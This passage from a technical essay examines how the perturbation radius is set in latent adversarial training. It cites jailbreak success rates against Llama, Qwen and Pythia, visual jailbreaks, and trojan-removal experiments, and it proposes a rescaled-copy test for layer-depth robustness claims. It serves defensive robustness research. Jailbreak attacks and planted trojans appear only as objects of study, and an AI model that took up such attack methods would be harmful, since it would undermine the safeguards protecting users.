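| He and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-3B | Layer 8 | 1.5 | From 99% to 10% |
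| He and colleagues | Pythia-1.4B | Layer 4 | 0.5 | From 97% to 14% |

These results show that radii up to twelve times apart can produce useful models. They don't show which radius is best, because they come from different tasks.

The differences are even larger at the embedding, the layer that turns each token into numbers. He and colleagues also tried a method that perturbs only the embedding, with a radius of 0.05, and it lowered GCG's success against Llama-3.1-8B from 97% to 8%. The two papers with a radius of 6.0 allow perturbations 120 times as large at the embedding and also perturb later layers. The residual connection carries each perturbation forward, so four perturbations of length 6 in the same direction add up to 24, not counting how the layers in between respond.

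The strongest evidence that ε is a training setting is that its value changed with the training method within the same model. When He and colleagues trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B, the best radius in their sweep at layer 4 was 1.0. Their own method, which needs less compute, trains only a small correction to the features and searches for perturbations on a pruned copy of the model. It used a radius of 0.5 at the same layer, on the same film reviews. For Pythia-1.4B, the radius was 0.5 when they trained all the weights and 0.2 with their own method. If ε measured how large a perturbation layer 4 should withstand, it would not depend on which weights the researchers trained.

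The radius and the layer also have to be tuned together. In the paper on personality traits, perturbing one layer at a time gave the largest safety gains at layers 8 to 16 and much smaller gains at the embedding and the final layers. Since activation size varies with depth, some of that difference may come from using the same radius at every layer.

### Per token or per passage

The two papers that use 6.0 don't specify whether the limit applies to each token or to the whole passage, and neither do Duddu and He. Sheshadri and colleagues write the activations as an array with one row per token, which fits either reading.

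He and colleagues come closest, writing the limit on the whole of δ and letting δ change only the last 20 tokens. Taken literally, this means a radius of 1.0 allows 1/√20, or 0.22, per token if the adversary spreads the change evenly. If the limit of 1.0 applied to each token instead, δ could have a total length of 4.5. Duddu and He train on passages of up to 2,048 tokens, and at that maximum the two readings of their radius of 2.0 differ by a factor of 45.

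If the limit covers the whole passage, a value tuned on short statements would be too strict for long documents, even in the same model and layer.

The adversary's steps may limit it more than the radius does. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* gives a learning rate of 0.001 for its 16 PGD steps. Suppose the search starts from zero and each step moves a feature by about the learning rate, as happens with sign-based updates and, roughly, with the popular Adam optimiser. No feature can then move by more than about 0.016. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 4,096 features per token, the perturbation of one token can reach a length of at most

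0.016 × √4,096 = 1.02.

A limit of 6.0 per token would never take effect, while a limit of 6.0 on the whole passage could take effect for passages of about 35 tokens or more. Duddu and He use eight steps with the same learning rate, which gives a distance of at most 0.51 per token, well below their radius of 2.0. With plain gradient steps, the distance would depend on the size of the gradient instead.

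This might partly explain why the paper on personality traits found diminishing returns beyond ε = 1. Qwen3-8B also has 4,096 features per token, so if the adversary took similar steps, it could hardly have used a larger budget per token. The plateau would then reflect the step size, and a faster search might have given a different curve. Researchers could easily check this by recording the length of the final perturbation along with ε.

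He and colleagues avoid the problem in their sweep by setting each step's length to ε/5, where ε is the radius. Eight steps can therefore cover 1.6 times the radius, so a larger ε actually allows a larger perturbation.

### When the features grow

A model can also defeat a fixed radius by enlarging its features, as the networks of Goodfellow and colleagues did. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow identified the same danger in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (2016), where they perturbed a text classifier's word embeddings while also training them. With a fixed limit on the perturbation, the model could learn very large embeddings.

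If the embeddings grow a hundredfold and the next layer's weights shrink to match, the penalty on the gradient falls to a hundredth of its value. Training therefore pushes the network toward this rescaling, which gives no protection against an attacker who changes the words.

Their remedy was to normalise the embeddings inside the model. If v_k is the embedding of word k and f_k is that word's share of the training text, the classifier receives

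v̄_k = (v_k − E) / √V,

where E = Σ f_j v_j is the average embedding, V = Σ f_j (v_j − E)² is the variance, and the operations apply to each feature separately. The perturbation goes in after the normalisation, so its size is in standard deviations, as in a whitened budget, and enlarging all the embeddings no longer helps the model.

The remedy controls the average size of the embeddings but not the size of each one. A word that makes up one millionth of the text contributes very little to V, so one of its features could be 100 standard deviations from the mean and add only 0.01 to a variance of 1. A model could still protect some rare words by giving them extreme embeddings, though the benefit would be small because these words appear so rarely in training.

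The danger is smaller when fine-tuning leaves most of the model frozen. Both papers that use a radius of 6.0 train adapters only inside the attention and feed-forward blocks, so the embeddings can't grow. Later activations can still grow, because some adapters sit on weights that write to the residual stream. But training is short, with 60 outer steps for Duddu and He and 30 for the paper on personality traits. Duddu and He also penalise the model for moving away from its original output probabilities, but this doesn't discourage growth that leaves the output the same.

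The less compute-intensive method of He and colleagues prevents training from enlarging the features that the adversary perturbs. In Llama-3.1-8B, the adversary perturbs layer 4 and the trainable correction comes at layer 8, so the features at layer 4 depend only on frozen weights. Full fine-tuning can enlarge those features. To account for this, one can measure the activations before and after training, or recompute the budget from each batch, as Kumari and colleagues did.

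Separate tests also limit the harm if a model makes the perturbation insignificant by enlarging its features. The adversarial loss will be very low, but the model will do no better against real attacks. The researcher will have wasted a training run, but the test results won't be misleading.

### What a tuned radius does not measure

One objection is that a tuned radius doesn't measure how robust the model is. In experiments by He and colleagues, Qwen-2.5-3B trained best with a radius of 1.5 and Llama-3.1-8B with 1.0, yet GCG succeeded five times as often against Qwen. Ranking the two models' robustness by training radius would therefore put them in the wrong order.

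Supporters can accept this, since they never claimed that ε was a measurement, any more than a weight decay of 0.01 is. But they have to provide a good set of tests, which sometimes reveal failures that no radius could. Results for Pythia-1.4B on two other tasks show this. For spam detection, latent adversarial training reduced GCG's success rate from 96% to 29%. For password checking, it reduced the rate only from 92% to 88%, while training on actual attack texts reduced it to 4%. He and colleagues suggest that latent training transfers poorly when the attacker's ten added tokens are nearly as long as the prompt.

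The examples used to tune the radius have to be separate from those used to test it. Duddu and He use 50 records for tuning and 100 for testing. He and colleagues measure attack success on 100 examples. If they also used those examples to choose the radius, the reported rates would be slightly too favourable. With 100 examples, a rate of 10% has a standard error of 3 percentage points, so a sweep can't reliably distinguish radii whose results differ by only a few points.

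Another objection is that a radius tuned on one model may not suit the next. The best radii in the sweep varied threefold across three models, though not all at the same layer. Duddu and He used one radius for three models, and the results differed. When questions to a private database asked the models to describe or spell out secrets instead of stating them, training reduced leaks from 94% to 23% in Ministral-8B and from 100% to 11% in OLMo-2-7B, but increased them from 61% to 89% in gemma-2-9b. Duddu and He attribute such increases to an unintended interaction between resisting one kind of leak and allowing another. The radius may also have suited gemma-2-9b less well, which a sweep on that model could test.

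The best evidence that a radius transfers between models comes from the paper on personality traits, which reused its Qwen3-8B radius on two other models. On Mistral-7B, the success rates of six attacks fell by 82% on average, but direct harmful requests still succeeded 33% of the time, and accuracy on the Lambada language test fell from 68% to 59%. Not every setting was carried over, since training ran for 8 steps instead of 30. A stronger adversary and longer training can both increase the effect on the model, so changing the number of steps may have compensated for a radius that was too large or too small. All three models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about much larger ones.

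For models of this size, tuning again is practical. Each training run in that paper takes a few minutes on one graphics processor, so trying five radii at five layers would take a few hours, plus the time for testing. The case for retuning is much weaker when the model is so large that a single run takes a lot of compute. A relative budget could then at least provide a better starting value than an absolute radius from another model.

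Tuning also matters when latent adversarial training is the baseline for a different defence. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* proposes a defence that steers a model's activations. It tests many steering strengths, which trade safety against usefulness, but only one radius for latent adversarial training. Latent adversarial training was safer than steering at its safest setting on three of the four models. On Llama-3.1-8B, it was about as safe as that setting but much less useful. The paper reasonably counts adjustability after training as an advantage of steering. But a smaller training radius might have made the Llama model more useful, so the result may not be the best that latent adversarial training can do.

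## Whether the choice of budget changes the findings

Separate tests reveal a poorly chosen training radius. But no later test corrects a comparison between layers, so the budget could determine which layer looks safer. Zhang and colleagues used one absolute budget for all layers and found that deeper layers are harder to attack. Casper and colleagues, however, found that whitening the budget made little difference to latent adversarial training, which might suggest that the choice is unimportant.

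### Depth and attack success

Zhang and colleagues attacked two image classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet152, at the input pixels and at the outputs of the first, third and last of their five blocks. The table gives the success rates of PGD at the smallest and largest of five budgets.

| Network and ε | Input | First block | Third block | Last block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, 0.003 | 98.8% | 50.3% | 22.3% | 6.5% |
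| VGG16, 0.015 | 99.9% | 98.5% | 93.5% | 35.2% |
| ResNet152, 0.003 | 88.1% | 65.5% | 43.1% | 1.6% |
| ResNet152, 0.015 | 99.4% | 99.1% | 98.5% | 7.3% |

This matters for split computing. Splitting the network at an earlier layer reduces the phone's computation, but Zhang and colleagues conclude that the features sent over the radio link are then more vulnerable.

Their explanation is Corollary 1, which extends their theorem about inputs and features to pairs of layers. Let T₁ be the features of one layer and T₂ those of the next. One attacker changes T₁, from which the network computes T₂′. Another changes T₂ directly, giving T₂adv. If both cause the same distortion, then

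I(Y;T₂′) ≤ I(Y;T₂adv),

so the features keep at least as much information about the label when the attack comes later. As with the theorem, the experiments hold ε equal instead of distortion, so they don't test this.

Zhang and colleagues add that a small loss of information early on is amplified as it passes through the network. The proof shows only that later layers can't restore lost label information, not that they lose more of it. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) compares clean inputs with attacked versions at every layer and finds that the effect of an attack can be concentrated at a few transitions between layers rather than growing evenly. If so, moving the cut could matter a great deal when it crosses one of those transitions and hardly at all otherwise, but three cuts per network are too few to tell whether this happens.

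### How much scale would erase the gap

One can calculate from these published success rates how different the activations would have to be for units to explain the whole gap. Zhang and colleagues did not do this calculation.

In VGG16, PGD reaches 35.2% on the last block at ε = 0.015. On the third block it reaches 22.3% at 0.003 and 50.1% at 0.006, so by linear interpolation it reaches 35.2% at

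0.003 + 0.003 × (35.2 − 22.3) / (50.1 − 22.3) = 0.0044.

If activations in the last block were about 3.4 times (0.015 / 0.0044) as large as in the third, the two blocks would be equally easy to attack at the same relative budget.

The factor is larger for ResNet152. The last block reaches only 7.3% success at ε = 0.015, while the third block already reaches 43.1% at ε = 0.003, so the factor exceeds 5. If success rose linearly from zero at ε = 0, the third block would reach 7.3% at about ε = 0.0005, which would make the factor about 30. Success usually rises slowly at first, so the true factor is probably between 5 and 30.

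These factors assume an l_∞ attack. Zhang and colleagues also ran PGD under l_2, where their ε is a mean square, so the factors for that attack would be the square roots of these, 1.8 for VGG16 and more than 2.2 for ResNet152.

The same calculation works for the other pairs of blocks and for Square Attack, which uses only the network's output scores. Each range covers all the budgets at which interpolation is possible.

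| Blocks compared | Factor for PGD | Factor for Square Attack |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, third and first | 1.6–2.0 | 1.0–1.1 |
| VGG16, last and third | 3.4 | 3.8–4.1 |
| ResNet152, third and first | 1.2–1.7 | 3.3–3.5 |
| ResNet152, last and third | above 5 | above 5 |

If two blocks differed only in units, the budgets they require would differ by the same factor for every attack and success rate. This is nearly true of VGG16's last and third blocks, but not of the first and third blocks in either network. With Square Attack, the budgets for the first and third blocks are almost the same in VGG16 and very different in ResNet152, whereas with PGD the difference is somewhat larger in VGG16 than in ResNet152. So units can't be the whole explanation, and how well each attack searches a given layer also matters. The figures for Square Attack on VGG16 are rough, though, because its success rate on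 the last block never exceeds 4.5%, and Zhang and colleagues say that rates can vary by 2 to 3 points with the device and random seed.

The number of features may matter as much as their size. In VGG16, with a standard 224 by 224 pixel image, the third block has a quarter as many output values as the first, and the last has an eighth as many as the third. With the same ε for each value, the permitted l_2 length is therefore 2 times as large at the first block as at the third, and √8 ≈ 2.8 times as large at the third as at the last. The corresponding PGD factors were 1.6 to 2.0 and 3.4. Allowing the same l_2 length at every block would therefore probably remove most of VGG16's depth effect, even if activations were the same size at every block.

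This explanation doesn't hold for the pixels, which are easier to attack than the first block's values even though there are fewer of them. It also explains only part of the difference in ResNet152, where the same calculation gives a factor of 2 between the third and last blocks, but the observed factor is above 5.

### What is known about the activations

Published measurements suggest that the sizes of VGG16's activations differ between layers in the opposite direction from the one needed. In *ParseNet*, Liu, Rabinovich and Berg (2015) combined features from several layers of a network based on VGG16 to label every pixel of an image. They found that features from lower layers were much larger than those from higher layers. Of the four layers they plot, two have values about a hundred times smaller than the other two. When they joined the features without scaling them, the large ones dominated,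 so they scaled each layer's features to a standard length before joining them.

If Zhang and colleagues' VGG16 follows this pattern, a relative budget would widen the gap between its blocks. For example, if activations in the third block are ten times as large as in the last, a relative budget that allows 0.0015 in the last block allows 0.015 in the third. Under this relative budget, PGD succeeds on 93.5% of images in the third block and on fewer than 6.5% in the last. Matching the l_2 lengths instead would shrink the gap.

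*Inside-Outside Net* (Bell, Zitnick and colleagues, 2015) gives a figure for the size of VGG16's features. Bell and colleagues' object detector also combines features from the network's third, fourth and fifth blocks, and they too had to normalise them first. They then multiplied the normalised features by about 1,000, a value measured on the training set, to restore the size that later layers expected from the fifth block. Each set of features has 512 × 7 × 7 = 25,088 values, so a length of 1,000 means a root mean square of 6.3, and an ε of 0.015 would be about a four-hundredth of that. However, separately trained copies of VGG16 can have activations of quite different sizes, so this figure may not apply to the copy that Zhang and colleagues attacked.

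For ResNet152, one would have to measure the activations, which takes one pass over a few hundred images.

### Depth under other budgets

Kumari and colleagues used their propagated budget to compare layers and found nearly the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues found. As they moved the attack deeper, accuracy under attack generally fell on all their datasets and recovered only in the last few layers.

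Unlike an absolute budget, a propagated budget lets the attacker make larger changes to the features wherever the earlier layers amplify pixel changes. This could explain the reversal, but so could differences between the networks tested. Kumari and colleagues tested adversarially trained classifiers, mostly on small images, whereas VGG16 and ResNet152 were ordinary classifiers of ImageNet photographs. Separating the two explanations would require testing both budgets on the same network.

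Another measure avoids units altogether. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) studies visual jailbreaks, images that get a model to comply with requests it should refuse. At each layer, it mixes the features of a successful jailbreak image with those of a natural one:

(1 − μ) · h_jailbreak + μ · h_natural.

Rescaling the layer doesn't change μ. At layer 11, the mixture had to keep more than 90% of the jailbreak's features to work, but it could keep less at deeper layers. An attacker moving in a straight line from the natural features toward the jailbreak's therefore has to cover more than 90% of the distance at layer 11 and less at deeper layers, which would make deeper layers easier to attack. But this is only one line through feature space, and the most harmful direction could be quite different.

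Ren, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, trained networks one layer at a time on handwritten digits and small greyscale pictures, and read a classification from each layer. Under attack, classifications read from deeper layers lost accuracy more slowly. The attacker changed the pixels in every case, so rescaling the hidden layers can't affect this comparison. The result is evidence about which layer to read a classification from, but it doesn't show which layers' features are safe to expose.

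Nasir and colleagues score each layer by dividing the shift in its features by the size of those features. Rescaling a whole layer also leaves this score unchanged. They treat a high score as a sign that the layer is a critical vulnerability, but the score measures how much the earlier layers amplify an input change, whereas an attack on the features themselves tests how the later layers respond.

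### Why whitening made little difference in training

Casper and colleagues trained models for three tasks. For each task, they planted eight trojans in the model, then fine-tuned it on clean data with ordinary adversarial training, latent adversarial training, or random perturbations of the hidden features. They varied ε, tested each model at several points during training, and plotted performance on clean data against robustness. The last column below gives the gain from latent over ordinary adversarial training, measured by the area under the curve of the best trade-offs.

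| Task | Model | Where the perturbation went | Additional gain from latent training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying ImageNet photographs | ResNet-50 | After the last residual block | 68% on new attacks, 68% on patch trojans, 1.5% on natural-feature trojans |
| Detecting descriptions of injuries | DeBERTa-v3-large | Layer 3 of 24 | 1.1% on new attacks, 1.0% on trojans |
| Generating text | Llama-2-7b-chat | Layer 4 of 32 | Better at removing trojans with one dataset, worse with another |

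Casper and colleagues repeated all three tasks with a whitened budget. They saw no clear difference from the ordinary l_p budget, so they pooled the two in their main results.

The sweep over ε probably explains much of this. If every neuron in a layer had a standard deviation of 0.5, a whitened budget of 2 would be the same as an ordinary budget of 1. A researcher who tries several values with each kind of budget will find a good one for both. Whitening can then help only by distributing the perturbation differently between neurons, and that effect seems to have been small here. The perturbed activations were also clipped to their range in the batch, which would further reduce the difference between the budgets.

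The whitening experiment also doesn't compare layers. Each task used the same layer for both budgets, so differences in scale between layers couldn't affect the result. To compare layers, Casper and colleagues ran a separate sweep on the injury classifier, with the budget set to a fixed proportion of the activation norm. They averaged three training runs per layer. Most early layers did fairly well, and layer 3 did best. They did not repeat the sweep with a single absolute ε, so we don't know whether that budget would have favoured a different layer. The sweep doesn't show which layer is easiest to attack either, because they scored the trained models on ordinary text and human-written deceptive passages.

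Casper and colleagues explicitly exclude an attacker who can access the hidden features. Their results are scores on images, texts and trojans, which don't include the budget ε. The result of an attack evaluation does include ε. Two budgets could therefore produce equally good models when used in training, but opposite rankings of the same layers when used in attack evaluation.

The image experiment gives some reason to doubt that deep features are hard to attack in general. The largest gains came from perturbing ResNet-50 just after its last residual block. At the same point in ResNet152, a similar network, PGD changed only 7.3% of answers at ε = 0.015. Training against such a weak attack would probably have helped little, so the radii that produced the gains were presumably larger.

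### The rescaled-copy test

Comparing several copies of one network that compute the same function but have features of different magnitudes would show which depth rankings depend on units. This experiment would take fairly little compute.

1. Take one trained network and choose the layers to compare.
2. At each layer, insert a multiplication by c just before the point of attack and a division by c just after it. The attacker's δ goes in between. Powers of two, such as 1/8 and 8, avoid rounding errors.
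3. Use different factors at different layers. One copy might shrink only the last block, and another might enlarge only the first.
4. Check that all copies give the same outputs on clean images.
5. Apply several budget rules, such as an absolute limit, a share of the activation norm, a whitened limit and a propagated one. Recompute any statistics they need in each copy.
6. Run the same attack on the same images over a wide range of ε, and rank the layers under each rule.

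The copies are the same classifier, so if the ranking differs between them, the difference is an artefact of the units. The only exception is when the budget represents a physical limit, such as interference of a fixed strength.

For the absolute budget, we can predict the effect of rescaling the features from Zhang and colleagues' figures. If the features of VGG16's last block were divided by 5, a perturbation of 0.003 would have the effect that 0.015 had before. PGD would then succeed on 35.2% of images there, compared with 22.3% at the unchanged third block. The last block would no longer be harder to attack than the third, although the network would classify every photograph as before. In ResNet152, dividing by 5 would raise PGD's success rate at the last block only to 7.3%, so a reversal would need a larger factor.

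The attack's step size has to scale with the budget, or the copies will differ because of the step size rather than the budget. Wang and colleagues found that PGD with badly scaled steps can do worse than random noise. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) reports a similar failure on cybersecurity data. PGD with steps of 0.01 was weaker than a single full-size step, and it became stronger only when its steps reached 0.05. Ten steps of 0.01 can move a feature by at most 0.10. If someone enlarged the features eightfold but kept the same steps, PGD's failure would wrongly appear to be caused by the network.

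*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) sets each step to a quarter of ε, so its 20 steps can cover five times the radius. The loss stopped rising before the last step. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) uses a detector that combines two blocks of features. Because the blocks may have different scales, each has its own limit, 25% of its mean absolute value, and the single attack step is 1.25 times that limit. If one block is multiplied by 8 and its mean is recomputed, its limit and step both grow eightfold. When the limit and step scale with the features in this way, PGD with sign-based steps and matching random starts should succeed on exactly the same images in every rescaled copy of the network. Any difference points to a programming error or a leftover absolute constant, such as a floor on the standard deviations.

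Norm, whitened and propagated budgets can all pass this test and still disagree about depth, so passing doesn't make a rule correct. Rescaling single neurons would separate them further, because a norm budget fails that version of the test and a whitened budget without a floor passes. If all the rules that pass found VGG16's last block hardest to attack, the depth finding wouldn't depend on which of them is used. On the evidence so far, a norm budget would probably preserve the finding, given the activation sizes that Liu and colleagues found. The results of Kumari and colleagues make the effect of a propagated budget much harder to predict.

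### Curves instead of single budgets

The test calls for a range of ε because a single value can hide a change in ranking. Bouniot, Audigier and Loesch (2021), in *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, point out that some image classifiers withstand small perturbations better and others large ones. Researchers often test at only one size, usually the one they trained with. Bouniot and colleagues instead measure accuracy over many sizes and report the average height of the curve:

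AUAC = (1/ε_max) ∫ accuracy(ε) dε, from 0 to ε_max.

For small photographs, ε_max has been set to 16/255, beyond which people begin to see the perturbation, or 30/255, beyond which they can no longer recognise the object. Hidden features have no such thresholds, and using the area alone doesn't solve the problem of units. If a copy of a network has features c times larger than the original's, its area up to ε_max equals the original's area up to ε_max/c, so with a fixed ε_max the copy will look more robust.

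The full curve is more informative. Multiplying a layer's features by c stretches its curve by a factor of c along the ε axis, which shifts the curve sideways if the axis is logarithmic. So if two layers' curves differ only by a sideways shift on a logarithmic axis, the scale of their features could explain the whole difference. If the curves cross on that axis, or one is steeper, no rescaling of a whole layer can make them match.

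In Zhang and colleagues' results, the choice of budget may change which of two networks appears more vulnerable. They varied the width of the compression layer in ResNet152 and concluded that cutting it from 12 channels to 3 made the features more vulnerable. But at ε = 0.03, one gradient attack succeeded on 79.5% of images with 12 channels and 75.0% with 3. They attribute this reversal to ordinary variation between runs, which is plausible, but it is hard to say more with only three budgets. The two compression layers were also trained separately, so their features may differ in size as well as number.

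The depth results allow a more definite check. For VGG16's last and third blocks, the PGD success rates give a factor of about 3.4 at two different budgets, as expected if one block's curve is the other's shifted sideways. If the rest of the curve shifts by the same factor, PGD should succeed on half the images in the last block at an ε of about 0.02, just above the largest value tested. For ResNet152, the rates at these two blocks don't overlap, so results at the published budgets can't show whether the curves have the same shape. Testing the third block well below 0.003 and the last block well above 0.015 would show whether they do.
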